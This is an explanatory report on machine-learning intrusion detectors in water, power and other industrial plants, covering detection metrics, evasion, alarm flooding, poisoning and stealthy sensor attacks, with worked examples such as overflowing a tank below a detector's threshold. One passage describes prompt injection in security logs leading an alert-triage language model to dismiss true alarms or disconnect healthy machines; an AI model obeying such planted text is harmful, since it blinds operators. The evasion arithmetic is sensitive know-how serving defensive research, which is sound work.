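# AI-based cyber defence and critical infrastructure: how detection can be defeated, who is exposed, and how to design for its failure

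## AI detection in critical infrastructure and the ways it can fail

Critical infrastructure means the facilities a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, waterworks, pipelines and railways. Most of them run on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical equipment like pumps, turbines and breakers. An intruder who reaches those computers can stop or wreck the equipment. Operators therefore install intrusion detection systems (IDS), software that monitors network traffic, machines or process readings and raises an alarm at signs of attack. Many of these products now contain a detector, a machine-learning model trained to distinguish attacks from normal operation using patterns in data.

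*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), contrasts an AI model failing at a bank, where someone might get a needless fraud alert, with an AI-enabled control system failing at a utility, where the power might go out. A detector's failure is one step removed from an outage because the detector monitors the plant and does not run it, but the failure gives an attacker time.

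### From the sensor to the control room

A sensor on a water main, for example, measures the pressure and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment. If the pressure is too low, the PLC commands a pump to raise it. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) calls the pump an actuator, its term for any machinery that changes the process. The loop between sensor, PLC and pump runs all day without human intervention. The PLC also sends the reading to the control room, where a screen (the human-machine interface) displays it to an operator and a database (the historian) stores it.

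Engineers number these layers. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) places sensors and actuators at Level 0, PLCs at Level 1, control-room screens and supervisory software at Level 2, the historian and other plant-wide servers at Level 3, and the company's office network at Level 4. Attackers typically break into the office network or a remote-access system and work their way down.

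An IDS can monitor several points along this route. A network detector usually takes a copy of the traffic from a switch, either between the PLCs and the control room or at the boundary with the office network. Copying traffic is safer than querying devices, since an unexpected query can disrupt an old controller. Some commercial products do both. Dragos (2026), a large seller of OT security, describes a platform that combines passive monitoring with active collection. A process detector analyses readings such as pressure and pump speed, which it gets from the historian or extracts from the same traffic. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software can block malicious activity as well as report it. It runs on individual computers, such as the workstations engineers use to reprogram PLCs, but PLCs rarely have the capacity to run it.

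Where a detector gets its data limits what it can catch. An attacker might falsify the pressure reading before it reaches the PLC. Cary and Cebul describe how false readings can make the system raise the real pressure past the safe limit. The same false reading then appears in the network traffic, on the operator's screen and in the historian. A process detector fed from Level 3 can detect the falsification only if the reading conflicts with data the attacker did not falsify, such as the flow downstream.

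### What the software looks for

The oldest method is the signature rule, which matches activity against known bad patterns, such as a particular malicious file, an address that criminals have used before, or a forbidden sequence of commands. Signatures are cheap and easy to explain, but they miss whatever nobody has catalogued. They also do badly against an intruder who uses the plant's own tools, because such activity looks like maintenance. Dragos' *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines* reports that 56% of the company's network penetration tests (break-ins staged with the owner's consent) revealed no ability to identify an adversary who used native administration tools.

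Learned detectors are meant to close that gap. Some train on labelled examples of attacks and normal traffic. Others train only on normal operation and flag departures from it. The second approach suits plants well, because a pumping station's activity is far more repetitive than an office's and examples of real attacks on it are scarce. However, a flagged departure may come from a fault such as a worn valve rather than an attack.

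More recently, vendors have added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, at the end of the chain. These models read alerts from other software, along with logs and notes, and then rank or summarise them for an analyst or propose a response. In some products they can also carry out the response. Because models in this role sort existing alerts, they cannot catch an attack that did not trigger one.

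### Recall, precision and false alarms

Three measures describe how well a detector performs. The table gives invented counts for a detector that classifies each of 100,000 minutes of operation, or about ten weeks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minutes under attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal minutes | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal events that it flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is only about 8% (90 out of 1,089), even though the other two figures look respectable. About eleven out of twelve alarms are false, and the control room gets around 14 false alarms a day.

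Precision is low because attacks are rare. If *p* is the share of events that are attacks, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then precision equals *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With *p* at one in a thousand, this detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half its alarms to be true. Most real plants are under attack for far less than one minute in a thousand. If the table had ten attack minutes instead of a hundred, precision would drop below 1%.

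Overall accuracy is nearly worthless here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time. Test results also depend on whether the tester counts attack minutes or whole attacks. The hundred attack minutes above might all belong to one attack, in which case a single early alarm could be enough. Missing the first ten minutes of that attack might be a disaster or might not matter.

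### Five ways the defence can fail

Evasion means altering an attack's observable traces until the detector classifies the activity as normal. For example, an attacker might change a valve's setting in many small steps instead of one large one. For simple detectors, mathematicians can calculate how large the alteration must be. In 2020, Cary and Cebul described the industrial version, in which an attacker uses machine learning to falsify data and hide a conventional attack from an anomaly detector.

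Alarm flooding relies on false positives rather than false negatives. The attacker provokes so many false alarms that operators miss or ignore the true ones. Cary and Cebul point out that the technique that hides an attack can also generate false alerts, which desensitise the people who read them. Recall may not fall at all, because the detector can still flag the real attack after staff have stopped reading its alerts.

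Poisoning happens earlier, during the detector's training. Operators have to retrain their models because plants change as engineers replace pumps and demand shifts with the seasons. An attacker who can corrupt the training data can shift what the model treats as normal. A crude form of poisoning takes no special skill, because an intruder who is already inside when the vendor records "normal" traffic will have their own traffic included in the baseline. This is plausible, since Cary and Cebul note that attackers have stayed inside industrial targets for as long as seven months before striking.

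Language models that sort alerts are vulnerable to prompt injection. Attackers write much of what ends up in a security log, including file names, user names and the text of web requests, and they can hide instructions there. Because the model receives the log and the analyst's instructions as one stream of text, it may follow the attacker's instructions instead. It might then label a true alarm as routine or, if it has permission to act, disconnect a healthy machine. Every number in the table can stay the same when this happens, because the detector itself still works.

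A detection product can fail without an attacker, for example when its licence lapses, its link to the vendor's cloud drops, or the vendor releases a faulty update. EDR software runs with deep privileges, so a bad update can crash the workstation it protects, and in a control room that can mean a blank screen. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, raises the possibility that an AI application or its data becomes unavailable overnight after a market correction. A failed detector is also easy to overlook, because it raises no alerts, just like a working detector on a quiet day.

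### After the alarm

An alarm prevents damage only if a person or another program acts on it. A person has to read it, decide that an intruder caused it rather than a failing part, and then isolate a machine or take over the process by hand. They may have only minutes to do this, because a pump can overload a pipe that quickly. Of the incidents Christopher surveyed, staff detected 27% within six hours of the break-in, and they contained only 25% of detected incidents within six hours of detection.

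Automatic blocking would be faster, but a wrongly blocked command can stop a plant just as an attack can, and few operators use it yet. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders by the security company Palo Alto Networks. Fifteen per cent contain incidents in minutes through automation, while just over half still sort alerts by hand or by a standard severity score.

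Deciding what to do after an alarm seems to be the weakest link. Dragos found that 82% of asset owners had not clearly settled when odd behaviour in the plant calls for a search for intruders. Process detectors report exactly this kind of behaviour, so most of these owners could buy an excellent one and have no rule for responding to its alarms. The ability to fall back on manual operation is also limited. In the 2026 survey that Christopher runs for the SANS Institute, a training and research company, only 15% of the 696 practitioners said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). Christopher told Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, that what happens after an alarm depends on rehearsal.

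### How many operators use AI detection, and how many have no monitoring

A detector needs data, and many plants collect very little. According to SANS Institute's *2024 ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey Reveals Significant Progress* (2024), the share of respondents with OT-specific monitoring rose from 33% in 2019 to 52% in 2024. It has not clearly risen since. Christopher found that 49% had OT-specific detection in 2025, 40% did not (24% planned to add it within two years and 16% had no plans), and 11% were unsure. Full coverage was also less common closer to the machinery. Twenty per cent of respondents had it at Level 3, 10% at Level 2, and 6% at the PLCs and the physical process, where an attack does its damage.

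People who answer a security trainer's survey probably care about security more than most, so the true picture is likely worse, though how much worse is hard to say. Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring, while Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) gives 30% as the share with "visibility". The company's field statistics are also inconsistent. The lessons-learned article reports substantial monitoring deficiencies in 46% of architecture reviews, whereas Dragos' *Launched* (2026) reports that only 46% of assessments found *adequate* monitoring. A chart in a Dragos customer briefing (2026) labels the 46% "OT Visibility Gaps", so the launch post most likely reversed the figure's meaning. The same briefing also presents 56% as the share with no OT visibility at all, although its own chart ties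 that number to the narrower problem of detecting native tools. It is believable that monitoring is widely lacking, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

SANS Institute's *SANS 2024 State of ICS/OT Cybersecurity* (2024) found that only 10% of respondents used AI in their OT security that year. By July 2026, 33.8% of respondents to a survey by the research firm Takepoint used AI for threat detection and alerting, 31.5% for network monitoring and anomaly detection, and 22.2% for incident response and triage, according to Nozomi Networks' summary, *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026). AI agents, which can take actions by themselves, were in production at 5.0%. Muncaster reports a similar level from the 2026 SANS survey, in which 33% were deploying AI or automation tools to cover staff shortages, most often for real-time threat and anomaly detection.

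These surveys drew on different people and asked different questions, so the difference between 10% and a third does not measure growth. A third is a fair guess for operators who answer such surveys. The share across all OT networks must be smaller, at least for network detectors, because a model cannot analyse traffic that the operator does not collect. If the lower Dragos estimate is right, fewer than one network in ten could have a useful network detector.

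Nearly all of these numbers come from or through companies that sell OT security products or training. Dragos sells monitoring and an AI product called EmberAI, and its chief executive, Lee, urges operators to deploy OT monitoring before they adopt AI. Dragos' *5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security* (2025) lists the company as a sponsor of the 2025 SANS survey, whose author once worked for Dragos. Claroty, another monitoring vendor, sponsors the 2026 edition. Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, which both sell OT security, paid for the Takepoint survey. SANS itself sells training and tends to recommend exercises.

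This is a reason to examine the convenient figures closely, though it doesn't make them false. Dragos (2026) claims that organisations with comprehensive OT visibility detected and contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 across the industry, and Lee takes this as proof that better detection brings better response. But organisations that can afford comprehensive monitoring can usually also afford more staff and better-separated networks, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring from the effects of these. It also covers monitoring in general, not learned detectors. Zorz offers somewhat better evidence, reporting that dedicated OT detection platforms caught 38% of the past year's incidents, more than any other method, though the other 62% came to light in other ways.

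In the Takepoint survey, just over a third of operators had controls against manipulation, adversarial inputs or supply-chain compromise of their AI tools. Only 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them.

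## The theory of evasion and of undetected harm

To test a detector against manipulation, an engineer first needs to define the attacker's goal exactly. For evasion, the goal is an optimisation problem: find the smallest change to an attack that makes the detector classify it as normal while the attack still works. The engineer needs to calculate the harm separately, because a process detector has to tolerate small errors from noisy sensors, and an attacker who stays within that tolerance can still push a tank or boiler into a dangerous state if the manipulation lasts long enough.

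### The smallest change that avoids an alarm

A detector works on a list of numbers, *x*, that other software computes from traffic or sensor readings. Researchers call these numbers features. One might be the count of packets in the last ten seconds, another the average pressure over the last minute. The model turns the list into a suspicion score, *s*(*x*), and raises an alarm if the score reaches a cutoff, *c*. An attacker whose activity would score too high looks for a change, δ, that solves this problem:

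Make δ as small as possible, subject to *s*(*x* + δ) < *c*, with *x* + δ still describing an attack that works.

*NetDiffuser* (2026), a study of AI-generated deceptive traffic, uses a close variant that weighs the size of the change against the model's error in a single formula. In alarm flooding, the attacker does the reverse, starting from harmless activity and looking for the smallest change that raises the score above the cutoff.

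*Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) lists several ways to measure whether a change is "small": the largest change to any one number, how many numbers are changed, and the straight-line distance between the original and altered data. Most of this research developed around image recognition, where the change has to be too faint for a person to see. In a plant, the number of readings changed often matters more, because an attacker who controls two sensors out of fifty can alter only those two readings, but perhaps by a lot.

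For a detector that adds up weighted inputs, the smallest change that evades detection can be calculated directly. Suppose the score is three times one input plus four times another, the cutoff is 10, and the attack scores 20. The smallest change that brings the score down to the cutoff lowers both inputs in proportion to their weights. Its length is the excess score divided by the length of the weight vector, so 10 / √(3² + 4²) = 2 units, and the attacker must go slightly further to get under the cutoff. An attacker who controls only the first input needs 10/3, or about 3.3 units. Having more inputs makes evasion easier if the attacker can change them all. With a hundred inputs of weight 1, lowering each by a barely noticeable 0.1 takes 10 points off the score.

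### With and without access to the model

A neural network has no such formula, but over a short distance its score behaves almost like a weighted sum. The local weights, called the gradient, give the rate at which the score would change if each input rose slightly. An attacker with a copy of the model computes the gradient, moves the inputs a little in the direction that lowers the score, and then recomputes the gradient because it differs at the new point. Zizzo and colleagues describe a quick but weak version that takes one big step, and another that takes many small steps and finds much better changes.

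Most attackers won't have a copy of the detector. *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for industrial detectors, tests two black-box attacks that don't require one. In a query-based attack, the attacker submits an input, sees whether it triggers an alert, adjusts it and tries again. In a surrogate attack, the attacker trains a substitute detector on similar data, uses gradients to find inputs that fool it, then tries those inputs on the real detector, hoping that both models make the same mistakes.

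Both are harder at a real plant than on a researcher's computer. A passive monitor sends its alerts to the control room and returns nothing to whoever sent the packets, so an intruder would also have to reach the alert console or guess from how the staff react. Every failed query also raises an alarm that somebody might read. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) criticises published attacks for assuming that attackers have unlimited queries and that they can get the training data or build a good substitute. The second criticism seems especially fair for process detectors, which learn the normal behaviour of one plant. It applies less to an intruder who has spent months inside recording that plant's traffic.

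Attackers can still evade a detector when they can't see its answers. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) describes an attack that needs neither queries nor a substitute model. Many detectors summarise packets in fixed time windows, so an attacker can change the summaries by slightly shifting the timing of their own packets. The method worked only on traffic with enough packets to redistribute, and a query-based attack succeeded more often.

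### From input numbers to real traffic

Of the conditions in the optimisation problem, researchers most often skip the last, which requires that the altered numbers still describe a working attack. Suppose a detector reads three features of a network connection: 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and an average of 500 bytes per packet. A gradient-based algorithm may bring the score under the cutoff by raising only the average, to 700. No connection can have those three values at once. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) notes that the unconstrained changes in its own experiments can yield records that no real flow could generate. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, treat their evasion results as a weakness of the model and not as proof that an attacker could send such traffic.

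The standard treatment is *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019). It separates the feature space, which holds the model's input numbers, from the problem space, which holds the real objects, such as programs or network traffic. A change counts as a real attack only if it meets four conditions in the problem space: (1) the attacker is able to make it, (2) the altered object keeps its malicious function, (3) the object looks plausible to a person who inspects it, and (4) the object survives any ordinary filtering before it reaches the model. Meeting these conditions usually changes other features too. For example, an attacker who pads packets to raise their average size also raises the byte count, which may push the detection score back up.

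Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful change in feature space is necessary for a real evasion but not sufficient. Feature-space results therefore overstate the danger. A feature-space search covers the input numbers of every real attack, plus many that correspond to no real attack, so it will succeed at least as often as a search restricted to real attacks, and with changes at least as small.

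Industrial equipment further limits the changes an attacker can make. Ghosh and colleagues require that falsified readings stay within each sensor's range and preserve the relationships between instruments, so that a tank's level rises when more water flows in. They also require consistency over time, because a detector that examines overlapping windows processes the same reading several times, and the attacker can't give it a different value in each window. For network traffic, Zizzo and colleagues point out that altering some fields would produce a malformed packet and make the attack fail, while encryption prevents the attacker from altering others.

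Feature-space measurements can also overstate a detector's security. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked an Android malware detector and a hardened version of it that forces an attacker to change more features. The hardened version was safer by the usual measure, the size of the change needed to evade it. But the attack copied harmless code from ordinary apps into the malware, and copying a bit more took almost no extra effort. It fooled both versions with every app that the researchers' tools managed to modify, usually within minutes. Malware has plenty of room for code that never runs, but a pressure reading has no equivalent, so the result probably applies better to detectors that scan files or traffic than to ones that monitor physical processes.

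### Alarm counts and missed attacks

If an attacker evades a detector, the number of alarms does little to help the operator notice that something has gone wrong. Suppose a network detector classifies a million events a day, ten of them malicious, with 99% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The table shows an average day before and after an attacker learns to evade the detector completely.

| | Detector works | Attacker evades it |
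|---|---:|---:|
| True alarms | 9.9 | 0 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total alarms | about 1,010 | 1,000 |

The total falls by 1%, which is less than it varies by chance. A count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32 either way (the square root of 1,000), even if false alarms occur independently. An analyst who knew the long-run average exactly would need roughly 40 days of counting before the drop reached two standard errors. In practice, false alarms come in bursts, which makes the drop even harder to detect. Running a known test attack wouldn't expose the problem either. Evasion changes the attack rather than the detector, so the detector would still flag the test even while it missed the intruder.

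Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed how little recall affects precision when attacks are rare. He used the example of a small computer network that produced a million log records a day and had two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, precision is 66% if recall is perfect and still 58% if recall drops to 70%. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, precision is about 2%, and Axelsson thought nobody would care about the alarms at that level.

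Axelsson also asked how likely an unflagged event is to be harmless. Like overall accuracy, this probability is close to 100% whatever the recall. A vendor could truthfully quote 99.999% for the detector in the table's second column, which catches nothing.

The same arithmetic applies to learned detectors. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions near one in a thousand. At a million events a day, one in a hundred means 10,000 false alarms. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) show in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that published results can hide this problem, because the usual graph of recall against false-alarm rate can look excellent for a detector with very low precision. They also checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten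 methodological faults and found at least three in every paper.

### How far a hidden error can grow

Attacks on a physical process vary in size, because a false reading can be off by a millimetre or a metre, whereas evasion of a network detector mostly either succeeds or fails. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) therefore asked how much harm an attacker can do without setting off the alarm, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*.

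Their main example is the cumulative-sum detector. Every minute, say, it predicts the next reading from a model of the process and measures the gap between the prediction and the reported value. It subtracts a small allowance, the slack *d*, and adds the remainder to a running total that cannot fall below zero. When the total exceeds a threshold *T*, the alarm sounds. If *e*ₖ is the gap in minute *k* and *S*ₖ the running total, then

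*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + |*e*ₖ| − *d*).

Keeping the total from falling below zero can only make it larger, so after *n* minutes it is at least the sum of all the gaps minus *nd*. If no alarm has sounded, the total is at most *T*, so the gaps add up to at most *nd* + *T*.

For a water tank, that sum is the hidden error. The detector predicts the next reading by adding the inflow to the last reported level and subtracting the outflow. An attacker who falsifies only the level sensor can report slightly less water than the tank holds, and the errors add up because the detector bases its next prediction on the false reading. The attacker can reach the limit exactly by hiding *T* + *d* in the first minute and a further *d* in every minute after that.

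Suppose a tank's rim is 60 cm above the level at which the PLC shuts the inlet. With a slack of 0.2 cm a minute and a threshold of 5 cm, the hidden error can reach 60 cm after (60 − 5) / 0.2 = 275 minutes, or just over four and a half hours. If the inflow is fast enough to fill the gap, the tank then overflows while the control room sees a normal level. With a slack of 0.05 cm a minute, the same attack takes 1,100 minutes, or more than 18 hours. Halving the threshold to 2.5 cm while keeping the slack at 0.2 cm delays the overflow by only 12.5 minutes, because the attacker can use up the threshold only once but gets the slack again every minute.

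A smaller slack means more false alarms. Suppose sensor noise and ripples on the surface produce an average gap of 0.1 cm a minute on a quiet day. With a slack of 0.2 cm, the running total keeps returning to zero. With 0.05 cm, it climbs by 0.05 cm a minute with no attacker present, passes 5 cm after about 100 minutes, and produces some 14 false alarms a day from a single tank. An operator who wants the smaller slack has to buy a less noisy sensor or build a more accurate model. In tests on water acidity in a small treatment plant, Urbina and colleagues found that an undetected attacker could push the acidity to a damaging level in less than three minutes against a simple model, but needed more than five against a better one.

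The detector could keep its own tally of the water and ignore the reported level when it makes predictions, but this would work for only a few days. The whole hidden error would show up as a gap every minute, so the attacker could not build it up in small steps. However, small errors in the flow meters would also accumulate, and after a few days the tally would be wrong even without an attack. The operator would then have to reset it to the reported level, which would make the tally include the false reading.

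Detectors with no memory do much worse. They compare each gap with a fixed limit and keep no record of it, so the attacker can add almost the full limit every minute. With a limit of 1 cm, the example tank could overflow in an hour. Most of the earlier detectors that Urbina and colleagues reviewed worked this way. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025) reports that cumulative-sum detection is still used relatively little in water distribution networks.

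Urbina and colleagues tested detectors on a real test tank with 30 cm of headroom. With a memoryless detector, attackers could spill water undetected unless the limit was so tight that false alarms became frequent. A cumulative-sum detector could prevent a spill in attacks that averaged 40 minutes, with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. The team called that rate tolerable, but it amounts to about eight false alarms a day for one tank, and a large waterworks has many tanks.

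Other checks can limit what the attacker can do undetected. Noise causes errors on both sides of a prediction, while the attack above always pushes in the same direction. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a test for such one-sided errors. To pass it, the attacker has to mix in errors of the opposite sign, which undo some of the attack's progress. Urbina and colleagues found that comparing related sensors also helped, provided that the attacker had compromised only one of them.

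### Where the bound stops holding

The tank is close to a worst case, because water that enters by mistake stays there. Many processes recover by themselves. A room, for example, loses heat faster as it gets hotter, so its temperature eventually stops rising. If a tenth of any disturbance fades every minute, the effect of a steady hidden push of 0.2 units a minute levels off at 2 units. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) derives such limits for processes whose disturbances die away, and shows that in other processes the attacks it studies can make the error grow indefinitely.

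The bound also assumes that somebody acts on every alarm. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) distinguishes a zero-alarm attack, which always stays under the threshold, from a hidden attack, which sets off alarms exactly as often as noise normally does. A zero-alarm attack might make an operator suspicious, because a detector that usually gives a few false alarms a day would suddenly go quiet. A hidden attack avoids this and is far more dangerous. The paper shows that the harm it can do has no upper limit, because the detector gives the same alarm for a large error as for a small one once the score is over the threshold. At a plant where staff dismiss eight alarms a day from a tank, an attacker could use those eight for jumps of any size the sensor can report, and *nd* + *T* would no longer limit the harm. A display that shows operators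 how far the score exceeded the threshold would at least make such jumps stand out.

An attacker who controls the actuators as well as the sensors can do more harm. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of work on such systems and describes the covert attack, in which the attacker drives the process off course and subtracts the effect from the sensor readings. If the attacker knows the system perfectly, the attack is provably undetectable from those readings, because the detector receives exactly the data it would receive in normal operation. A better model or a lower threshold would not help, and only a measurement outside the attacker's control could reveal the attack.

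An attacker is unlikely to know a plant perfectly, and *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) works out what happens when the attacker's model is slightly wrong. If the model reproduces 95% of the plant's response, the other 5% remains in the readings. Whether a detector can find it depends on the noise. A small error might reveal the attack in a plant with clean signals, but noisy signals require a detection threshold so high that an attacker with a less accurate model can get through.

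Attacks through the actuators alone are riskier for the attacker, who cannot choose the exact number that the detector receives, as they could by falsifying a sensor. Someone who tampers with a generator's commands has to predict how the whole grid will respond, including how much electricity customers will use in the next few seconds. In simulations by Urbina and colleagues, a controller that corrects for accumulated error brought the grid's frequency back to normal despite such an attack, but the temporary swing could still be large. They note that a sudden deviation of more than half a hertz can damage generators beyond repair.

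### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Urbina and colleagues launched a series of ordinary attacks at their treatment plant, and the cumulative-sum detector caught all of them. They then assumed an attacker who knew the model, the test and the threshold, and who designed each attack to stay just below the threshold. The detection rate against that attacker is zero by definition. Lowering the threshold doesn't change the rate, because the attacker scales the attack down, but it does reduce the harm. The team therefore proposed judging a detector by the greatest harm an undetected attacker can do per unit of time, set against the average time between false alarms.

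*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who uses that knowledge. The order matters because a defence can defeat every existing attack without removing the weakness those attacks exploit. For instance, some defences scramble the gradient, so an algorithm that follows it fails to find the small changes that fool the model. Those changes still exist, and a different search method can find them.

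Defences tested in this way have a poor record. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers broke ten methods for spotting deceptive inputs, then all seven defences that relied on scrambled gradients among the nine examined from a 2018 conference, and then thirteen more published between 2018 and 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which reports on those thirteen, describes a case in which the inventors' own adaptive attack did hardly better than an attack that ignored the defence, a warning sign which suggests that the adaptive attack was poorly designed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls tests without adaptation "of very limited utility".

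Most of these defences protected image classifiers, but the pattern has recurred with language models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks against a range of defences. With adaptive attacks, the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one model and by 11.5 percentage points on another. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), about Google's language model, observes that many academic evaluations still use only fixed attacks.

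Someone breaking into a rural waterworks probably won't know the detector's threshold to two decimal places, but there are still reasons to test against an attacker who does. Hashemi and colleagues compare this to designing buildings for a thousand-year earthquake, since a plant that is acceptably safe against the strongest attacker is also safe against weaker ones. Pierazzi and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. Zizzo and colleagues add that anyone planning more than a very simple attack on a plant has to learn how its process behaves anyway. These are good arguments for running the worst-case test, but its result doesn't predict how well a detector will work in practice. A detector that fails against an all-knowing attacker may still stop most of the people who actually try, so an operator choosing between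 two products would want to know how each performs against both kinds of attacker.

Mathematical certificates offer a way out of the cycle of defence and attack. For some models, researchers can prove that no change to the input below a certain size will alter the classification. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that for image models the certified changes are typically too small for people to see, and that the methods need a lot of computing. Certificates are also limited in a plant because they cover only small changes, and an attacker who controls a sensor can make large ones.

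### What has to be measured

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for evasion. A real evasion is guaranteed if a successful change exists in feature space and the attacker can set every feature independently to any permitted value. Image pixels fit this second requirement fairly well, but network traffic and pumping stations rarely do, because their features depend on each other. Most industrial cases therefore meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, and the only way to find out whether a working attack exists is to try to build it.

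The formulas also need inputs that must be measured or assumed. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day because reliable figures were hard to get. Axelsson also assumed a limit on operators' patience, based on studies of power stations and paper mills because there seemed to be no experiments on it in computer security. Those studies suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. The right slack for a tank depends on how its sensor and pumps behave in winter and summer, which an engineer can learn only by recording them. *nd* + *T* measures centimetres of false reading, not damage. If the tank has a float switch that the attacker cannot reach over the network, the switch might close the inlet long before the water reaches the rim.

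## Laboratory tests of detectors that watch physical processes

Researchers can't attack a working waterworks to test its detector, so they test on recorded data, simulations and miniature plants. In these tests, small changes to sensor readings have defeated most of the learned process detectors that researchers tried to fool. How far the results apply to a real plant depends on what each experiment allowed the attacker to read, change and try out.

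### The SWaT and BATADAL datasets

Tests of these detectors often use two water datasets. One, SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), comes from a miniature plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a plant that cleans five gallons of water a minute in six stages, using 51 sensors and actuators. The researchers who made the dataset ran the plant for eleven days and recorded every reading once a second. They launched no attacks in the first seven days and 36 in the last four, trying for example to overflow tanks or burst pipes. According to *SRLR* (2025), about 12.14% of the 449,919 records from the attack period were made during an attack.

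BATADAL, the "Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms", began as a competition and uses a simulated town water network. Its data consist of hourly readings of 43 signals, including tank levels, pump flows and pressures, for a year of normal operation and two later periods with seven attacks each (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026, in *PIA*). The attacks last 24 to 110 hours. In most of them the simulated attacker already hides the effect to some degree, for example by replaying old readings.

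Both datasets contain far more attack time than a real plant would see, which inflates measured precision. In SWaT, some sensors, such as one for water conductivity, also drifted out of their earlier range during the last four days even when nobody was attacking. A detector trained on the first week would flag this harmless drift. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2020) reported the problem in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* and dropped the chemical sensors. Other researchers had rescaled the test data using its own statistics, which gives the detector information it would not have in a plant. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* that the testbeds they used, though real and operational, are not on the scale of industrial plants.

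### Early attacks on power and water detectors

Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, tested two classifiers, a decision tree and a random forest, on data from a scaled-down power grid with two generators and four protective relays. A decision tree sorts records through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest takes a vote among many such trees. The team assumed that an attacker had the data but not the classifiers, so they trained a substitute neural network, used it to find the most influential inputs, and altered those inputs in the attack records. They measured performance with F1, a score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. The paper reports that, at the most damaging settings, F1 fell by 16 percentage points for the random forest and 20 for the decision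 tree.

Other numbers in the paper don't quite fit this. The paper gives the forest's F1 as 0.67 before the attack and 0.57 at its worst, a drop of 10 points. At most settings, the alterations raised the forest's score. The classifiers also did badly on unaltered records. The team changed only the attack records, yet the forest flagged 6,149 of the 8,989 normal ones, a false-alarm rate of 68%. The experiment was early evidence that classifiers of this kind can be fooled, but the 16- and 20-point figures are not a good measure of how easily.

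In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019), Erba, Taormina and colleagues attacked an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings. It reproduces unfamiliar readings badly, so a large error triggers the alarm. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) treats detectors of this type as the standard baseline on such testbeds. BATADAL's attacks already included concealment, so Erba's team simulated the attacks again without it and then added its own.

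An attacker who could rewrite all 43 readings could cut the detector's recall from 60% to zero without machine learning, by replaying readings from an earlier day. When the attacker controlled fewer than about 95% of the readings, replay usually raised recall, because the old readings clashed with the live ones. The team therefore built a second attack, in which the attacker records normal traffic, trains an autoencoder on it, and uses that network to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones, without ever querying the detector. With control of all the readings, this attack cut recall to 14%.

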